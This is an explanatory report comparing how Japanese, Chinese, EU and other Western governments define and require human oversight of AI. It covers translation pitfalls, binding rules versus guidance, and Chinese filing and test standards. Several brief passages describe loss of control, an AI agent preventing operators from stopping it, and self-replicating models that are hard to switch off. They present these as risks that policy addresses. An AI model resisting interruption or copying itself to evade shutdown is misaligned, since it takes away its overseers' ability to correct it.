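# Human oversight in Japanese and Chinese AI governance compared with Western approaches to AI safety

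## What would count as a difference in substance?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that a named person can understand, check, override or stop an AI system while it is in use. It serves the broader aim of human control, which means that people keep the final say over AI. Governments in East Asia, Europe and North America use different terms for that aim. Japanese officials write of "human-centred" AI. In China, an expert committee of the science ministry called in 2021 for AI that is "always under human control", and President Xi Jinping used almost the same words in his Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 (Sheehan, 2024, *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*). Western countries usually use the term "AI safety", and much of the debate about it concerns catastrophic risk, meaning very large harm from, for example, mass-casualty weapons, large cyberattacks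 or loss of control. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they can no longer correct or stop it.

The vocabulary of these texts is weak evidence for two separate philosophies, one about who is in charge and the other about what might go wrong, because different governments use the same terms and sometimes change their own. The European Commission published *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* in 2019, and EU legislators later made the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI a purpose of their AI Act, as the Commission's *Article 1* page shows. China joined the United States and the EU in signing the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which deals with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute, a public body that tests AI models, the AI Security Institute. The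 Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* treats the new name as a sign of changing views on risk and of a possibly dangerous narrowing of focus.

Comparisons of values are not much more helpful. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) contrasts American and European attention to individual rights with the greater weight China gives to societal interest and economic competitiveness. That may be a fair reading of the preambles, but it doesn't establish what a hospital in Osaka, Shanghai or Lyon has to do differently. It also groups the United States with the European Union before anyone has compared their rules.

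### Three meanings of "human control"

"Human control" can mean that a person checks one decision. For example, a loan officer reads the file before the bank sends a refusal that an algorithm proposed. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, addresses cases of this kind in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). The checklist covers decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on people, and in which bias or error could lead to discrimination.

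The phrase can also mean that an operator is able to stop a system, without anyone having to check each output. If an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks and acts on other systems) starts sending wrong instructions to a power grid, an engineer must be able to halt it, and the agent must not be able to prevent her. Loss of control is the failure of this ability. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) drew up the second Singapore Consensus, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of the Japanese and British institutes and of a Chinese state think tank. Its companion report on agents lists "interruptibility" and "human oversight" as separate principles.

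Finally, the phrase can mean that a state can direct an industry by deciding which models may reach the public, what they may produce, and whose technology they run on. For years, senior Chinese leaders called for AI that is "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". Sheehan judges from the context that they meant national security and sovereign control rather than the technical safety of the systems.

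These abilities are independent. A government can decide every model launch in the country while no patient or borrower ever gets a human to review their case. A company can build a reliable stop button in a country whose government does not direct AI development at all. So a commitment to human control is indefinite unless it specifies which people have that control.

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

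The vocabulary for the person who works with a system is more technical. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* name three approaches, which are now common well beyond Europe.

- **Human in the loop:** the system cannot complete an action until a person approves it. A radiologist must sign an AI-drafted report before it goes to the ward.
- **Human on the loop:** the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. An analyst monitors a fraud filter and lifts a wrongly placed block on a card.
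- **Human in command:** people decide what the system is for and whether to use it at all. A hospital board withdraws a triage tool.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes the first two without relying on the metaphor, by asking what happens if the person does nothing. She is a "gate", and stands in the loop, if no output follows, and a "switch", on the loop, if the output follows anyway. One person can be both. In the paper's example of a self-driving car, the driver has to confirm each lane change (a gate) and may overrule the route (a switch). Emergency braking is too fast for her to intervene, but she may be able to exercise a kind of control in advance by setting its sensitivity.

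The question is useful because writers apply the labels loosely. *Human Agency and Oversight*, an online guide, repeats the EU expert group's definition of human in the loop as a capability for human intervention in every decision. A switch that let a person intervene would meet that definition. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) defines human in command as ultimate authority over a system's objectives, but its example is a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects an AI's safety predictions in a clinical trial. This is much the same as its example of human in the loop, a researcher who confirms an AI's choice of trial participants.

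Even when a human must approve each decision, the approval may stop very little. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), this is the strongest form of control and the slowest, and it turns into rubber-stamping as the volume grows. In an experiment it recounts, people who saw an algorithm's score made no more accurate decisions, and in some conditions the racial disparity in their decisions widened, because they anchored on the score. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns of an illusion of control when an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means. For AI agents, Bengio and colleagues consider it impossible for humans to approve every action in a long chain. They report that two AI companies, Anthropic and Perplexity, both describe approval fatigue as a core weakness, because users get used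 to the prompts and click. They propose placing human decisions at chosen points, according to how risky and how reversible the action is. Two rules that both put a human in the loop therefore differ in substance if one requires a signature and the other requires a trained person with the time and authority to refuse.

### Words that mislead in translation

The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) means both safety and security. In writing on AI it can refer to extreme risks, a model's cybersecurity or the policing of political content, and Sheehan writes "safety/security" where the context is ambiguous. Decoding China's *Security* explains that the Chinese state tends to use the word to mean protecting Communist Party rule. Chinese regulators' standard for generative AI lists 31 "safety" risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", according to the China Media Project's *How China Sees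 AI Safety* (2025). Translators at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that an earlier version covered algorithmic bias and leaks of personal data, which regulators elsewhere would recognise, alongside instructions for answering questions about China's political system.

Reading censorship into every use of *anquan* would be just as wrong. In July 2024, the Party leadership called for an AI safety system in a major policy decision from its Third Plenum. The clause appears among provisions on food and drug safety, biosecurity and disaster relief, while a different section covers generative AI content. Sheehan concludes that the leaders meant large-scale threats to the public.

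In the official English translation of the same clause, China is to "institute oversight systems" for AI safety. Sheehan translates it more literally as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system". The overseer here is a regulator who supervises companies, but a European lawyer who reads "oversight" will think of a person who watches a machine.

可控 (*kekong*) means "controllable" and describes AI that someone can keep within set limits, without specifying who. In the leaders' older formula, the implied controller was the state. In a 2024 article in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, the author wrote of the "safety and controllability of general-purpose large models" and called for research into safety technology. That usage sounds much closer to an engineer's concern.

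English readers are most likely to confuse the Chinese 以人为本 (*yi ren wei ben*, literally "taking people as the basis") with the Japanese 人間中心 (*ningen chushin*), because translators render both as "people-centred" or "human-centred". The Japanese term refers to AI that serves human dignity and extends human abilities. The Chinese term appears in the first version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework. Asia Growth Partners' *AI Safety Governance Framework*, a consultancy summary, describes that framework's approach as "people-centered, AI for good". In Chinese, 人 can mean a person or people in general, so the phrase does not specify whether the individual or the population is at the centre. The EU also uses "human-centric", so three policies have essentially the same label in English.

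### Rules, guidance, standards and speeches

How much a statement about human control matters also depends on whether it appears in a binding rule or in guidance. A binding rule, such as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act on human oversight of high-risk systems, is a law or regulation whose breach has legal consequences. Guidance is an official document of recommendations that carries no penalty of its own, such as Japan's AI Guidelines for Business or China's Framework 3.0 of September 2026. Smuha, in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, observes that regulators around the globe mostly issued guidelines and recommendations while the EU opted for binding rules. As a contrast between the EU and everyone else, this is overstated, because China's internet regulator had issued binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes before the EU adopted its Act.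 Guidance also exists within the EU, where AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, publishes a guide to human oversight that expressly has no legal force.

Technical standards are harder to classify. A standards body sets out how to test, log or document something, and companies often follow the standard voluntarily. But a law can make the standard the normal way to prove compliance, and ignoring it then becomes expensive. The Spanish guide is a stopgap until harmonised European standards are available. In China a company must file a model with the internet regulator before launching it legally, and the China Media Project describes meeting the regulator's standards as a condition. But in its introduction to the final Chinese text, *Cybersecurity Technology*, the research centre CSET doubts that the stricter measures can be enforced, given the cutthroat competition among Chinese developers.

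Speeches and official summaries of leadership meetings bind nobody, but they can be good evidence of where a government is heading. The newsletter AI Safety in China described one such summary from Beijing, which mentioned technology monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response for AI, as a possible sign that new standards or regulations would come sooner. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) similarly cites a standards roadmap as evidence of growing Chinese concern about loss of control, though such concern does not by itself place obligations on companies.

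### The test

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) show how much a comparison of texts can establish. They collected 44 documents in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American, coded 430 passages in the original languages and graded the overlap as strong, moderate or weak. They found at least moderate overlap in every major category of risk except privacy. They found less overlap on what to do about the risks, with only weak overlap on liability, risk assessments and the disclosure of information.

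Their material on chemical weapons shows why a shared worry is not yet a shared policy. President Biden's executive order on AI, since rescinded, treated the danger as a matter of how much a model adds to what an attacker could already do. A Chinese state-linked think tank included hazardous chemicals in its model tests too, but under "content security", in a group with gambling and pornography. A developer could pass the Chinese test by making the model refuse certain questions and learn little about what the Americans wanted to know. (The grades rest on discussion between two of the authors, without a formal measure of agreement, and the American side has changed since. The method has aged better than the scores.)

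A comparison of policies therefore has to go below the vocabulary, and five questions are enough to do it:

1. Which harm does the text address?
2. Who holds the control?
3. What must that person or body do?
4. At what stage: during development, before release, in use, or after an incident?
5. What follows if they do not do it?

Two texts differ in substance if their answers to the five questions differ, even where the words are identical. If only the words differ, the difference is rhetorical.

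In a hypothetical example, countries A and B adopt the same clause, "AI systems that affect the public shall remain under human control," and then write rules to implement it. Country C requires "trustworthy AI" instead and never mentions human control.

| | Country A: "human control" | Country B: "human control" | Country C: "trustworthy AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Unfair refusal of a loan | Spread of banned political content | Unfair refusal of a loan |
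| Who holds control | The bank's loan officer | The national regulator | The bank's loan officer |
| Required act | Review and approve each refusal | Examine and license the model | Review and approve each refusal |
| Stage | In use, before the refusal takes effect | Before release | In use, before the refusal takes effect |
| If ignored | Fine for the bank | Ban on the model | Fine for the bank |

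A and B have only a sentence in common. A and C have the same policy under two names, so a bank that complies in one could use the same procedure in the other.

Real cases will be less tidy. Suppose a fourth country copies A's rule into guidance and drops the fine. Four answers match and the last does not, so the difference is substantive, but it concerns only enforcement between governments that want the same thing, and it may shrink in practice if the banks comply anyway. A speech usually contains an answer to the question about harm but not to most of the others, and a missing answer counts as neither a match nor a disagreement. The test therefore works only between texts of a similar kind. Xi's initiative and the AI Act differ greatly, but mostly because one is a statement of principles and the other is a statute.

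## What does Japan require under the name of human-centred AI?

Japan's series of documents on "human-centred" AI began in 2019 with a statement of values and now includes guidance for businesses, a statute and a Cabinet plan. No general law requires companies to keep a person in charge of an AI system, but the guidance recommends several kinds of human oversight. It puts most of them under safety and fairness, and uses "human-centred" mainly to describe the purpose that AI should serve.

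### From the Social Principles to a statute

The most detailed document in the series is the current guidance for businesses, *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2* (2026), from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. It is based on the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, which a government council on innovation strategy adopted in March 2019. The council expected AI to help create Society 5.0, the government's name for a society that merges digital and physical systems to achieve economic growth and solve social problems together. Its basic values were dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability. Under dignity, it warned against a society in which people depend too heavily on AI and in which AI is used to control human behaviour. It said people should use AI as a tool and take up more creative or challenging work. These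 concerns are about AI's effect on people's lives, and a company could address them without giving anyone the means to stop an AI system.

The Social Principles concern society as a whole and have no legal force, but they called on businesses to adopt their own principles for developing and using AI, according to the *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2"* (2026). The communications ministry had two sets of guidelines, one on AI research and one on the use of AI, and the economy ministry had a third on governance inside companies. In April 2024 the two ministries merged all three into version 1.0 of the Guidelines. The *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.0"* (2024) linked the new document to Society 5.0 and to Japan's role in talks at the G7, the G20 and the OECD. Version 1.2 followed on 31 March 2026.

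The Guidelines cover three kinds of organisation. Developers build and train models, providers put them into products and services, and business users work with those products and services. One company can be all three, and the categories also include ministries and city halls. The Guidelines do not cover people who use AI privately or those who only supply data.

The ministries call the Guidelines "non-binding soft law". They say they chose this form because laws lag behind the technology and detailed obligations might hold back innovation in a country that hopes AI will help with its shrinking workforce. They also warn that too many precautions could reduce the benefits of AI. The sanction they describe is commercial, in that a company may lose business if the public finds its efforts inadequate.

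The AI Promotion Act (in full, the Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of AI-related Technology) followed in June 2025 and took full effect that September. It led to a second, shorter guideline, which the government's AI Strategic Headquarters issued in December 2025. This guideline is easy to confuse with the ministries' Guidelines, which the Act did not turn into law. The AI Basic Plan also dates from December 2025, and the Cabinet revised it in July 2026. The plan assigns tasks to ministries, so companies cannot breach it, but it may affect them through public spending or later rules.

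| Document | Date | Who is addressed | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Principles of Human-Centric AI | March 2019 | Society as a whole | Statement of values |
| AI Guidelines for Business | Version 1.0 in April 2024, version 1.2 in March 2026 | Businesses and public bodies that develop, provide or use AI | Guidance, no penalties |
| AI Promotion Act | In full effect since September 2025 | Chiefly the government | Statute, no fines |
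| Guideline under Article 13 of the Act | December 2025 | Government, research institutes, businesses and citizens | Guidance, no penalties |
| AI Basic Plan | December 2025, revised July 2026 | Ministries | Cabinet policy |

### What the principle asks of a company

The Guidelines contain ten common principles, and "human-centric" is the first. Under this principle, the ministries ask companies to respect the human rights in Japan's constitution and in international agreements, and to act so that AI extends human abilities and lets different people pursue their own well-being. They tell companies not to build or use AI to manipulate people's decisions or emotions. Companies should take particular care when profiling people in matters that seriously affect their rights. They should also act against disinformation, make AI accessible to vulnerable people and consider its environmental impact.

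This list includes almost nothing about a person checking or stopping a machine. The nearest item is a warning about automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's answer too readily. The ministries suggest training staff in the limits of AI and want anyone who approves an AI's judgement to think through the reasons independently first. This is good advice against the rubber-stamping that weakens human oversight elsewhere, but it covers how a person should approve a judgement without establishing when that approval is required.

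The clauses on human oversight appear under principles other than the human-centred one. Under safety, the ministries ask companies to "ensure controllability that allows humans to control AI as necessary", which includes regular and objective monitoring. How much control is needed depends on the system, its purpose, and the severity and likelihood of harm from its use or from "unintended AI behaviors". Companies should also decide in advance what to do if a system becomes unsafe. Under fairness, they should consider timely human intervention "rather than letting AI make the decisions alone".

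The controllability clause settles some of the test's five questions and leaves others open. It addresses rights violations and unintended behaviour, and it applies during development, provision and use. But it assigns control only to "humans", who could be a developer's engineers or a customer's office staff. It requires them to control the system "as necessary", and the company judges what is necessary. A company that judges badly faces no legal consequence unless another statute applies.

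The ministries are more specific about people affected by AI outputs. If a business wants to use an AI output to help evaluate an individual, it should tell that individual, and a human should make a reasonable judgement while allowing for automation bias. If the person asks for an explanation, the business should give one. This comes close to the first meaning of human control, in which somebody checks a single decision, and it makes clear when the check should happen and whom it should benefit. All of this is still advice. The ministries do use the word "required" in a nearby footnote about court orders to disclose information, but there the obligation comes from the court.

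"Human intervention" can also mean rather little in the Guidelines. The ministries recommend it for systems that produce realistic text, images or sound, because such polished output can mislead people. Their examples of how to involve human judgement are a watermark showing that AI made the content and a better user interface. A watermark may well help a reader judge an image, but nobody has to approve the image before it appears and the reader cannot withdraw it, so the watermark is neither a gate nor a switch in Baum and Laux's sense.

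### Agents and machines that act

Version 1.2 added AI agents and physical AI, meaning AI that senses and acts in the physical world. The two came first on the revision agenda in AIガバナンス検討会's *AI事業者ガイドライン更新に向けた論点* (2025), an issues paper from the secretariat of a government study group on AI governance. The Japanese law firm Oh-Ebashi (2026) counts these additions among the most significant changes in the new version.

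The ministries define an agent as a system that "perceives its environment and acts autonomously to achieve a specific goal". A footnote includes limited autonomy in this definition, so it covers simple office tools as well as systems that run alone for hours. Physical AI takes in information through sensors, works out how to reach objectives set by humans, and carries out its strategy "without human intervention".

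Because of this last phrase, a delivery robot that waited for a person's approval before every movement would not fit the ministries' definition of physical AI. A strict human in the loop therefore cannot be the general model for these machines, and the ministries do not propose it. People can still choose a robot's objectives, limit where it goes and keep the means to halt it.

The main text contains the definitions but no separate duties for agents. The practical advice is in the appendices, where the ministries explain how a company might carry out the principles. According to Oh-Ebashi, the risks they name there include:

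- unintended actions that result from autonomous behaviour
- more points at which an attacker can get in, and more methods of attack
- mechanisms so complex that control becomes harder
- the generation of malicious code

The first and third of these come closest to the Western discussion of loss of control. An agent that misreads an instruction and cancels the wrong orders has acted in an unintended way, but its operator may need only a minute to stop it. Stopping the cancellations is harder if the operator cannot tell which of several connected agents is sending them. In Oh-Ebashi's account, the appendix treats this difficulty as a problem of complexity and does not describe a system that resists correction.

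Oh-Ebashi reports that, in response, companies should build in mechanisms that incorporate human judgement, apply least privilege, and consider data left in hardware. Least privilege is a computer security rule that a user or program gets only the access it needs for its task. For example, an AI travel agent might read an employee's calendar and reserve a hotel room without having access to the payroll. If it goes wrong or an attacker takes it over, the damage stays within those limits.

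Human judgement depends on somebody noticing a problem in time. Least privilege works even when nobody is watching, because somebody set the limits beforehand, like the braking settings in Baum and Laux's example. But it does not help when the mistake lies within the agent's permissions, for instance if the travel agent books forty rooms in the wrong city.

### Is human approval a "de facto requirement"?

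Some commentators on version 1.2 treat human approval of an agent's external actions, such as placing an order or changing a file, as a de facto requirement. TIMEWELL, a Japanese company that sells AI products and consulting, used the phrase "Human-in-the-Loop Mandate" in one article's headline. In another article, it explained that the new version does not make human review mandatory and that "expanded description" is the safer way to characterise the change.

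The second article is right about the text, because a mandate would need a binding rule and the ministries describe the whole document as voluntary. In their *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Appendix Ver1.2"* (2026), they tell companies to adapt the accompanying worksheet to their own business and say they need not adopt every item. The wording about agents is also looser than "approval". A mechanism that incorporates human judgement could be a confirmation button before each purchase or an alert when spending passes a limit.

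However, "de facto" is a claim about practice, and guidance can acquire force without a penalty of its own, for example through customers. *What Actually Changed in Version 1.2 of Japan's AI Business Operator Guidelines* (Hamamoto, 2026) addresses readers whose customer or parent company has asked them to make sure they are "covered" for the new version. Hamamoto works for TIMEWELL and has an interest in such readers, but the situation is plausible, and a supplier that wants the contract will not reply that the document is voluntary. The state is also a customer, and its May 2025 guideline on buying and using generative AI takes the ministries' Guidelines into account.

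The other route is through the duties of company directors. Clifford Chance's *Still no fines, still no mandates* (2026), a briefing by an international law firm, advises that following the separate guideline under the AI Promotion Act would count in directors' favour if an AI incident led to a dispute about whether they had met their duties to the company. The same reasoning probably extends to the ministries' Guidelines, since a director who ignored official advice on agents would have to justify that choice after an accident.

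Both routes make it prudent for a company to have some human control over its agents and to keep a record of it, but neither gives it a specific reason to have a human approve every external action. For example, a wholesaler in Osaka might let an agent reorder stock by itself up to ¥200,000 and send larger orders to a manager. The wholesaler could defend this arrangement under the Guidelines, even though nobody approves the small orders, because it has built human judgement into the process and limited the agent's powers. Approval of every external action is better described as "recommended practice" than as a "de facto requirement". Hamamoto himself reads version 1.2 as less about new rules than about settling what words mean.

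### What the Act lets the government do

The AI Promotion Act lets the government investigate improper uses of AI, advise the organisations involved and publish information, but it sets no fines. Clifford Chance notes that the government may also take "other necessary measures" where somebody uses AI for improper purposes or by inappropriate methods, and that the Act does not clearly define the limits of these measures.

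Those words could matter more than the absence of fines. Before the bill reached parliament, Japanese media reported that the government might publicly name offenders. The December 2025 guideline does not mention naming, so companies cannot tell from it when a ministry might name them. Large firms in particular may prefer to cooperate early. But this undefined power does not show that Japan requires any particular form of human oversight, because nobody can say in advance what conduct would trigger it.

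The guideline itself has a wide audience. It is meant for national and local government, research institutes, businesses and citizens, and its businesses include foreign companies that provide or use AI services in Japan. It asks all of them for voluntary measures suited to their circumstances, and it does not define the "appropriateness" in its own title. Clifford Chance lists six areas in which research institutes and businesses should act:

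- internal governance, in line with international standards
- explanations of training data and outputs
- information that lets users use AI properly
- safety, including measures against misuse and malfunctions
- plans to keep the business running if AI fails
- consideration for holders of copyright and other rights

Human oversight is not a separate item on this list, though a company could include it under governance or safety. In the law firm's summary, the "human-centred values" behind the guideline are respect for dignity and fundamental rights, compliance with the law, and growth with widely shared benefits. The two guidance documents use the term in much the same way, to describe the goals of AI policy more than human checks on AI systems.

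Clifford Chance finds many of these elements conceptually aligned with the duties of providers of high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act. Oh-Ebashi reports that Version 1.2 of the ministries' Guidelines now refers companies to the EU's list of high-risk uses as an aid in classifying their own risks. A Japanese company can therefore use the European list to classify its systems and still decide for itself how to handle the riskiest ones. Under the test, Japan's answer to the question about harm may match the EU's, but its answer about consequences does not.

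Existing laws still apply to AI in Japan. The ministries remind companies that these include the Act on the Protection of Personal Information, intellectual property law and the rules of individual sectors. A business that mishandles personal data through a chatbot can break a binding rule, but the breach depends on how it handled the data, not on whether a person was overseeing the chatbot.

### Catastrophic risk and the Hiroshima Process

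Japan addresses the largest risks mainly through international commitments that it helped to write. In May 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 started the Hiroshima AI Process to develop common rules for generative AI. It produced principles for everyone involved with AI and a code of conduct for organisations that develop the most advanced systems, which G7 leaders endorsed in October 2023. The ministries reproduce both in the Guidelines and ask these developers to follow the code as well as the ten principles.

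The code is far more specific about extreme harm than the rest of the document. Developers commit to pay attention, as appropriate, to the following risks when they test:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- offensive cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software
- the ability to control physical systems and interfere with critical infrastructure
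- models that copy themselves or train other models
- a chain reaction that could affect a whole city or field of activity

On weapons, the code covers how an advanced system could "lower barriers to entry, including for non-state actors". President Biden's executive order described the danger in the same way. Japan has accepted this part of the Western agenda in terms that American or British testers would recognise.

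Developers should use both internal and independent external tests, in secure environments and at several points before release. They should publish what a model can and cannot do and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Those results should bear on the model's "fitness for moving beyond the development stage", but the developer decides whether to release it. The code sets no level of danger at which a release must stop, and it gives no authority the power to refuse one. The ministries note in their preface that some countries check advanced systems before they reach the market. They advise companies with business abroad to watch those rules but propose no such check for Japan.

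Since February 2025, developers have been able to report publicly on how they follow the code, in a scheme that the G7 runs with the OECD. By March 2026, 25 organisations had submitted reports, nine of them Japanese. The ministries "expect" developers who comply with the code to participate, but do not penalise those who decline. They report that participants found the exercise useful for coordinating teams, comparing themselves with international standards and seeing where their resources went. These self-reported benefits do not show that any company made a model safer or delayed a release. Still, the published reports give outsiders something to check.

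Loss of control is harder to find in these documents. The code's list includes self-replication, which is relevant because a model that has copied itself elsewhere is difficult to switch off. Another clause asks organisations to share information on "attempts by AI actors to circumvent safeguards", but it concerns human misuse, since "AI actors" in these documents are people and organisations.

The ministries do use the phrase "loss of control" in their advice to developers, where it refers to a robot linked to an AI system. They list it alongside inappropriate output as a risk to reduce with guardrails, meaning technical limits on what a system can do. This suggests a faulty machine, for example in a warehouse or a care home. Such a fault could kill someone, and preventing it is a serious engineering task, but nothing in the passage suggests an AI system that evades its operators.

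The risk table in the appendix outline has 21 entries, including false outputs, life-threatening accidents, excessive dependence, misuse, unemployment and energy consumption, but not loss of control. This indicates what the ministries expect an ordinary Japanese business to worry about. It does not prove that they dismiss loss of control, because they say the table is not exhaustive, and a runaway system could cause one of the listed accidents.

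This is partly because most companies that consult the Guidelines buy AI from somebody else, and advice on self-replicating models would be of little use to a regional bank. The ministries assign the deeper problem to developers, whose role in version 1.2 includes alignment, which means adjusting a model to behave in line with human intentions and values. They do not specify how much alignment is enough or how a developer should demonstrate it. The government also set up an AI Safety Institute in February 2024 to study evaluation methods.

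Japanese guidance on cyber risk addresses two problems. The Hiroshima code covers attacks carried out with the help of AI. The security principle in the Guidelines covers attacks on AI, in which an outsider alters or stops a system, and the communications ministry's March 2026 technical guidelines on AI security have the same focus. Protecting systems from such attacks also supports human control, because an operator cannot rely on a system that an outsider can redirect. But it does not limit what a capable model may do for a malicious user.

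### Deployment as part of the principle

Japan's policy documents combine caution on people's behalf with enthusiasm for AI, often in the same clause. The "human-centric" principle in the Guidelines ends with an expectation that companies will treat dignity, inclusion and its other values as preconditions, and then improve the performance of AI "as much as possible" for people's benefit. Two of the other common principles are fair competition and innovation. The ministries urge managers to see AI governance as an investment in growth rather than a cost.

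In this view, a machine that works by itself can be human-centred. According to Oh-Ebashi, the ministries see physical AI as a way to relieve labour shortages, improve safety, and support nursing care and daily life. The appendix outline adds shop robots that serve customers, drones that deliver goods, and an agent that runs a company's social media from posting to analysis. These systems are valuable partly because they save human attention, so a robot that needs constant supervision would do little to help a care home that cannot find enough night staff.

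That makes it harder to read "human-centred" as a promise of human oversight. The policy focuses on whether a resident of the care home is safer and keeps her dignity, and whether the staff have time for work that needs a person. An approach built on oversight would start with who is watching the robot and whether they can stop it. The two can be compatible, since the Guidelines also call for controllability. They conflict when supervision is expensive, and the Guidelines then let the business decide how to balance them, advising it to match precautions to the risk.

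The ministries expect AI to change how work is divided between people and machines, and they ask companies to retrain their staff. They list excessive dependence and unemployment among the risks, and the text still includes the 2019 warning about a society that relies too heavily on AI. But they set no limit on how much of a job a company may hand over to AI.

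## What do China's binding AI rules control?

China has no general AI law, but companies that offer AI to the Chinese public must obey several sets of rules. Most of these concern what an AI service may produce and how it may affect its users. Regulators and companies hold nearly all the control, and the rules rarely require a person to check an AI system's decisions about individuals.

Regulators have added a new set of rules for each new kind of service. Provisions on recommendation algorithms, which choose the posts, videos or products that each user sees, took effect in March 2022. Provisions on "deep synthesis", the Chinese legal term for deepfakes and other generated media, followed in January 2023, and interim measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023. Since September 2025, companies have also had to put a visible label on generated content and a hidden one in the file's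 metadata. The newest rules, in effect since 15 July 2026, cover "human-like interaction services" such as AI companions. According to *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, the rules are cumulative, so the maker of a companion app also has to comply with the older ones.

Article 2 of the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A hospital could build a model for its own doctors, or a laboratory could train a very capable model and keep it in-house, without following these measures. Ethics rules issued in March 2026 cover more research. Latham & Watkins reports that organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks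 must set up committees to review it, and that some high-risk work also needs an expert review.

### From training data to launch

Suppose a company in Hangzhou wants to release a chatbot. The interim measures tell it to assess the chatbot's security but not how. The details are in a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which took effect in November 2025 and supports the filing process. The work proceeds roughly as follows:

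1. The company samples each source of training data. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", it may not use that source.
2. It trains and tests the people who label the data. Where labels serve to make the model safer, a second person must approve every item.
3. It writes at least 2,000 test questions about the standard's 31 risks and puts at least 1,000 of them to the model. At least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.
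4. It writes 500 more questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer, and tries at least 300 of each. The model should refuse at least 95% of the first group and at most 5% of the second.
5. It carries out a security assessment and files its algorithm with the authorities. Article 17 of the interim measures requires this of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a phrase broad enough for most public chatbots.
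6. After launch, it watches for faults. If it discovers illegal content, Article 14 obliges it to stop generating and spreading the content, correct the model, for example by further training, and report to the regulators.

The second step contains the clearest example of a human in the loop in the process, because a reviewer must approve each safety label before it counts. The reviewer checks training data, but nobody has to approve the chatbot's answers to users. The company must employ monitoring staff in proportion to the size of the service, and their duties include analysing complaints and keeping up with national policy.

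The questions that the model should answer include ones about China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs". To pass, a company therefore has to produce a chatbot that discusses these topics acceptably, not one that refuses to discuss them.

Article 17 requires companies to file before launch, which in effect lets the authorities decide whether a service can launch, although the article does not mention a licence. The authorities can also inspect a service later. Under Article 19, the company must then explain where its training data came from and how its algorithms work.

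### Workers, children and socialist values

The duties protect quite different people and interests, sometimes within a single article.

| Who or what the duty protects | What the company must do | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Users' privacy | Collect no unnecessary personal information, and answer requests to correct or delete it | Generative AI measures, Article 11 |
| Users who want to stop | End a companion service promptly when the user asks | Human-like interaction rules, Article 19 |
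| Platform workers | Protect pay and rest when an algorithm assigns their jobs | Recommendation provisions, Article 20 |
| Children | Offer minors no virtual partners or relatives, and get a guardian's consent for other companion services to under-14s | Human-like interaction rules, Article 14 |
| Groups that face discrimination | Prevent bias by ethnicity, sex, age, health and other traits in data and design | Generative AI measures, Article 4(2) |
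| The political order | Uphold "Core Socialist Values" and produce nothing that incites subversion or separatism | Generative AI measures, Article 4(1) |

Article 20 requires a food delivery platform to consider couriers' hours and pay when it designs the software that assigns their orders, but it does not entitle a courier to have a manager review an individual order. Any such claim would rest on China's data protection law.

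Article 11 of the 2022 provisions uses the phrase "manual intervention" to mean that platforms should have staff who can step in to make sure that home pages, trending lists and pop-up windows show information in line with mainstream values. This is closer to an instruction to an editor than to a safeguard against automated decisions, although a European reader searching the Chinese rules for human intervention might mistake it for such a safeguard.

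Rules that are mainly about other subjects also have political aims. Article 1 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's provisions on deep synthesis, *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), lists promoting core socialist values as an aim, ahead of protecting citizens' rights. The Cyberspace Administration, the national internet regulator, leads on most of these rules.

### AI companions

The July 2026 rules come closest to a Western idea of consumer protection. They apply to services that imitate a person's personality and way of talking to offer continuing emotional contact. Customer service bots, work assistants and teaching tools are exempt unless they do this too.

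Providers of human-like interactive AI services may not aim to replace users' social contacts or create dependence. Article 18 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese translation of the full rules, requires them to remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use. Article 19 gives users a right to leave, which is a real switch in Baum and Laux's sense. Users can stop the service with a keyword or voice command, and the provider may not prolong the conversation to keep them there.

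Article 13 requires providers to step in, offer help and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact if a user shows clear signs of suicide or self-harm. A December 2025 draft had required a person to take over the conversation in such cases. Regulators dropped that requirement from the final text and left the means to the provider, which could in principle rely on an automated message and an automated call.

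Two Chinese legal scholars, 董 and 汪 (2026), object in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* that the rules identify vulnerable people by too simple a standard. They want providers to consider a user's mental state as well. The current standard could miss a lonely adult in a depressive episode because he is neither a minor nor elderly, although Article 13 would still protect him in a crisis.

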